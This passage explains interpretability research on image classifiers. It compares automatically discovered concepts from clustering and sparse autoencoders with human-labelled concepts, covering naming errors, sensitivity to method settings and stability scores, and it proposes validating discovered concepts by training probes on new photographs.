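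The drawback of a discovered concept is that it is defined only by the images that activate it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to name some of theirs, and it produced "rugby" for a concept of people in sports shirts and "flexible" for one of limbs. A human-defined concept comes with labelled images, so researchers can measure a probe's errors on new ones and run controls. To do the same for a discovered concept such as "wheel on the road", someone would first have to make a test set.

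The discovered concepts also depend on the method's settings. Kowal and colleagues note that a different way of choosing the number of regions could produce a different graph. They find concepts separately for each class, so their method can't show whether tow trucks and school buses share a "wheel" concept. The sparse autoencoders share concepts across classes, but the concepts changed when the researchers varied how many could be active at once. The stability score between the resulting sets was 0.76 in an earlier layer and 0.70 in the last, where 1 would mean identical sets.

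Researchers can combine the two approaches by using clustering or an autoencoder to find a candidate concept, then collecting new photographs that do and don't show it. If a probe trained on those photographs recovers a similar direction, that is evidence that the concept's name is right, and its links to other concepts become easier to check.
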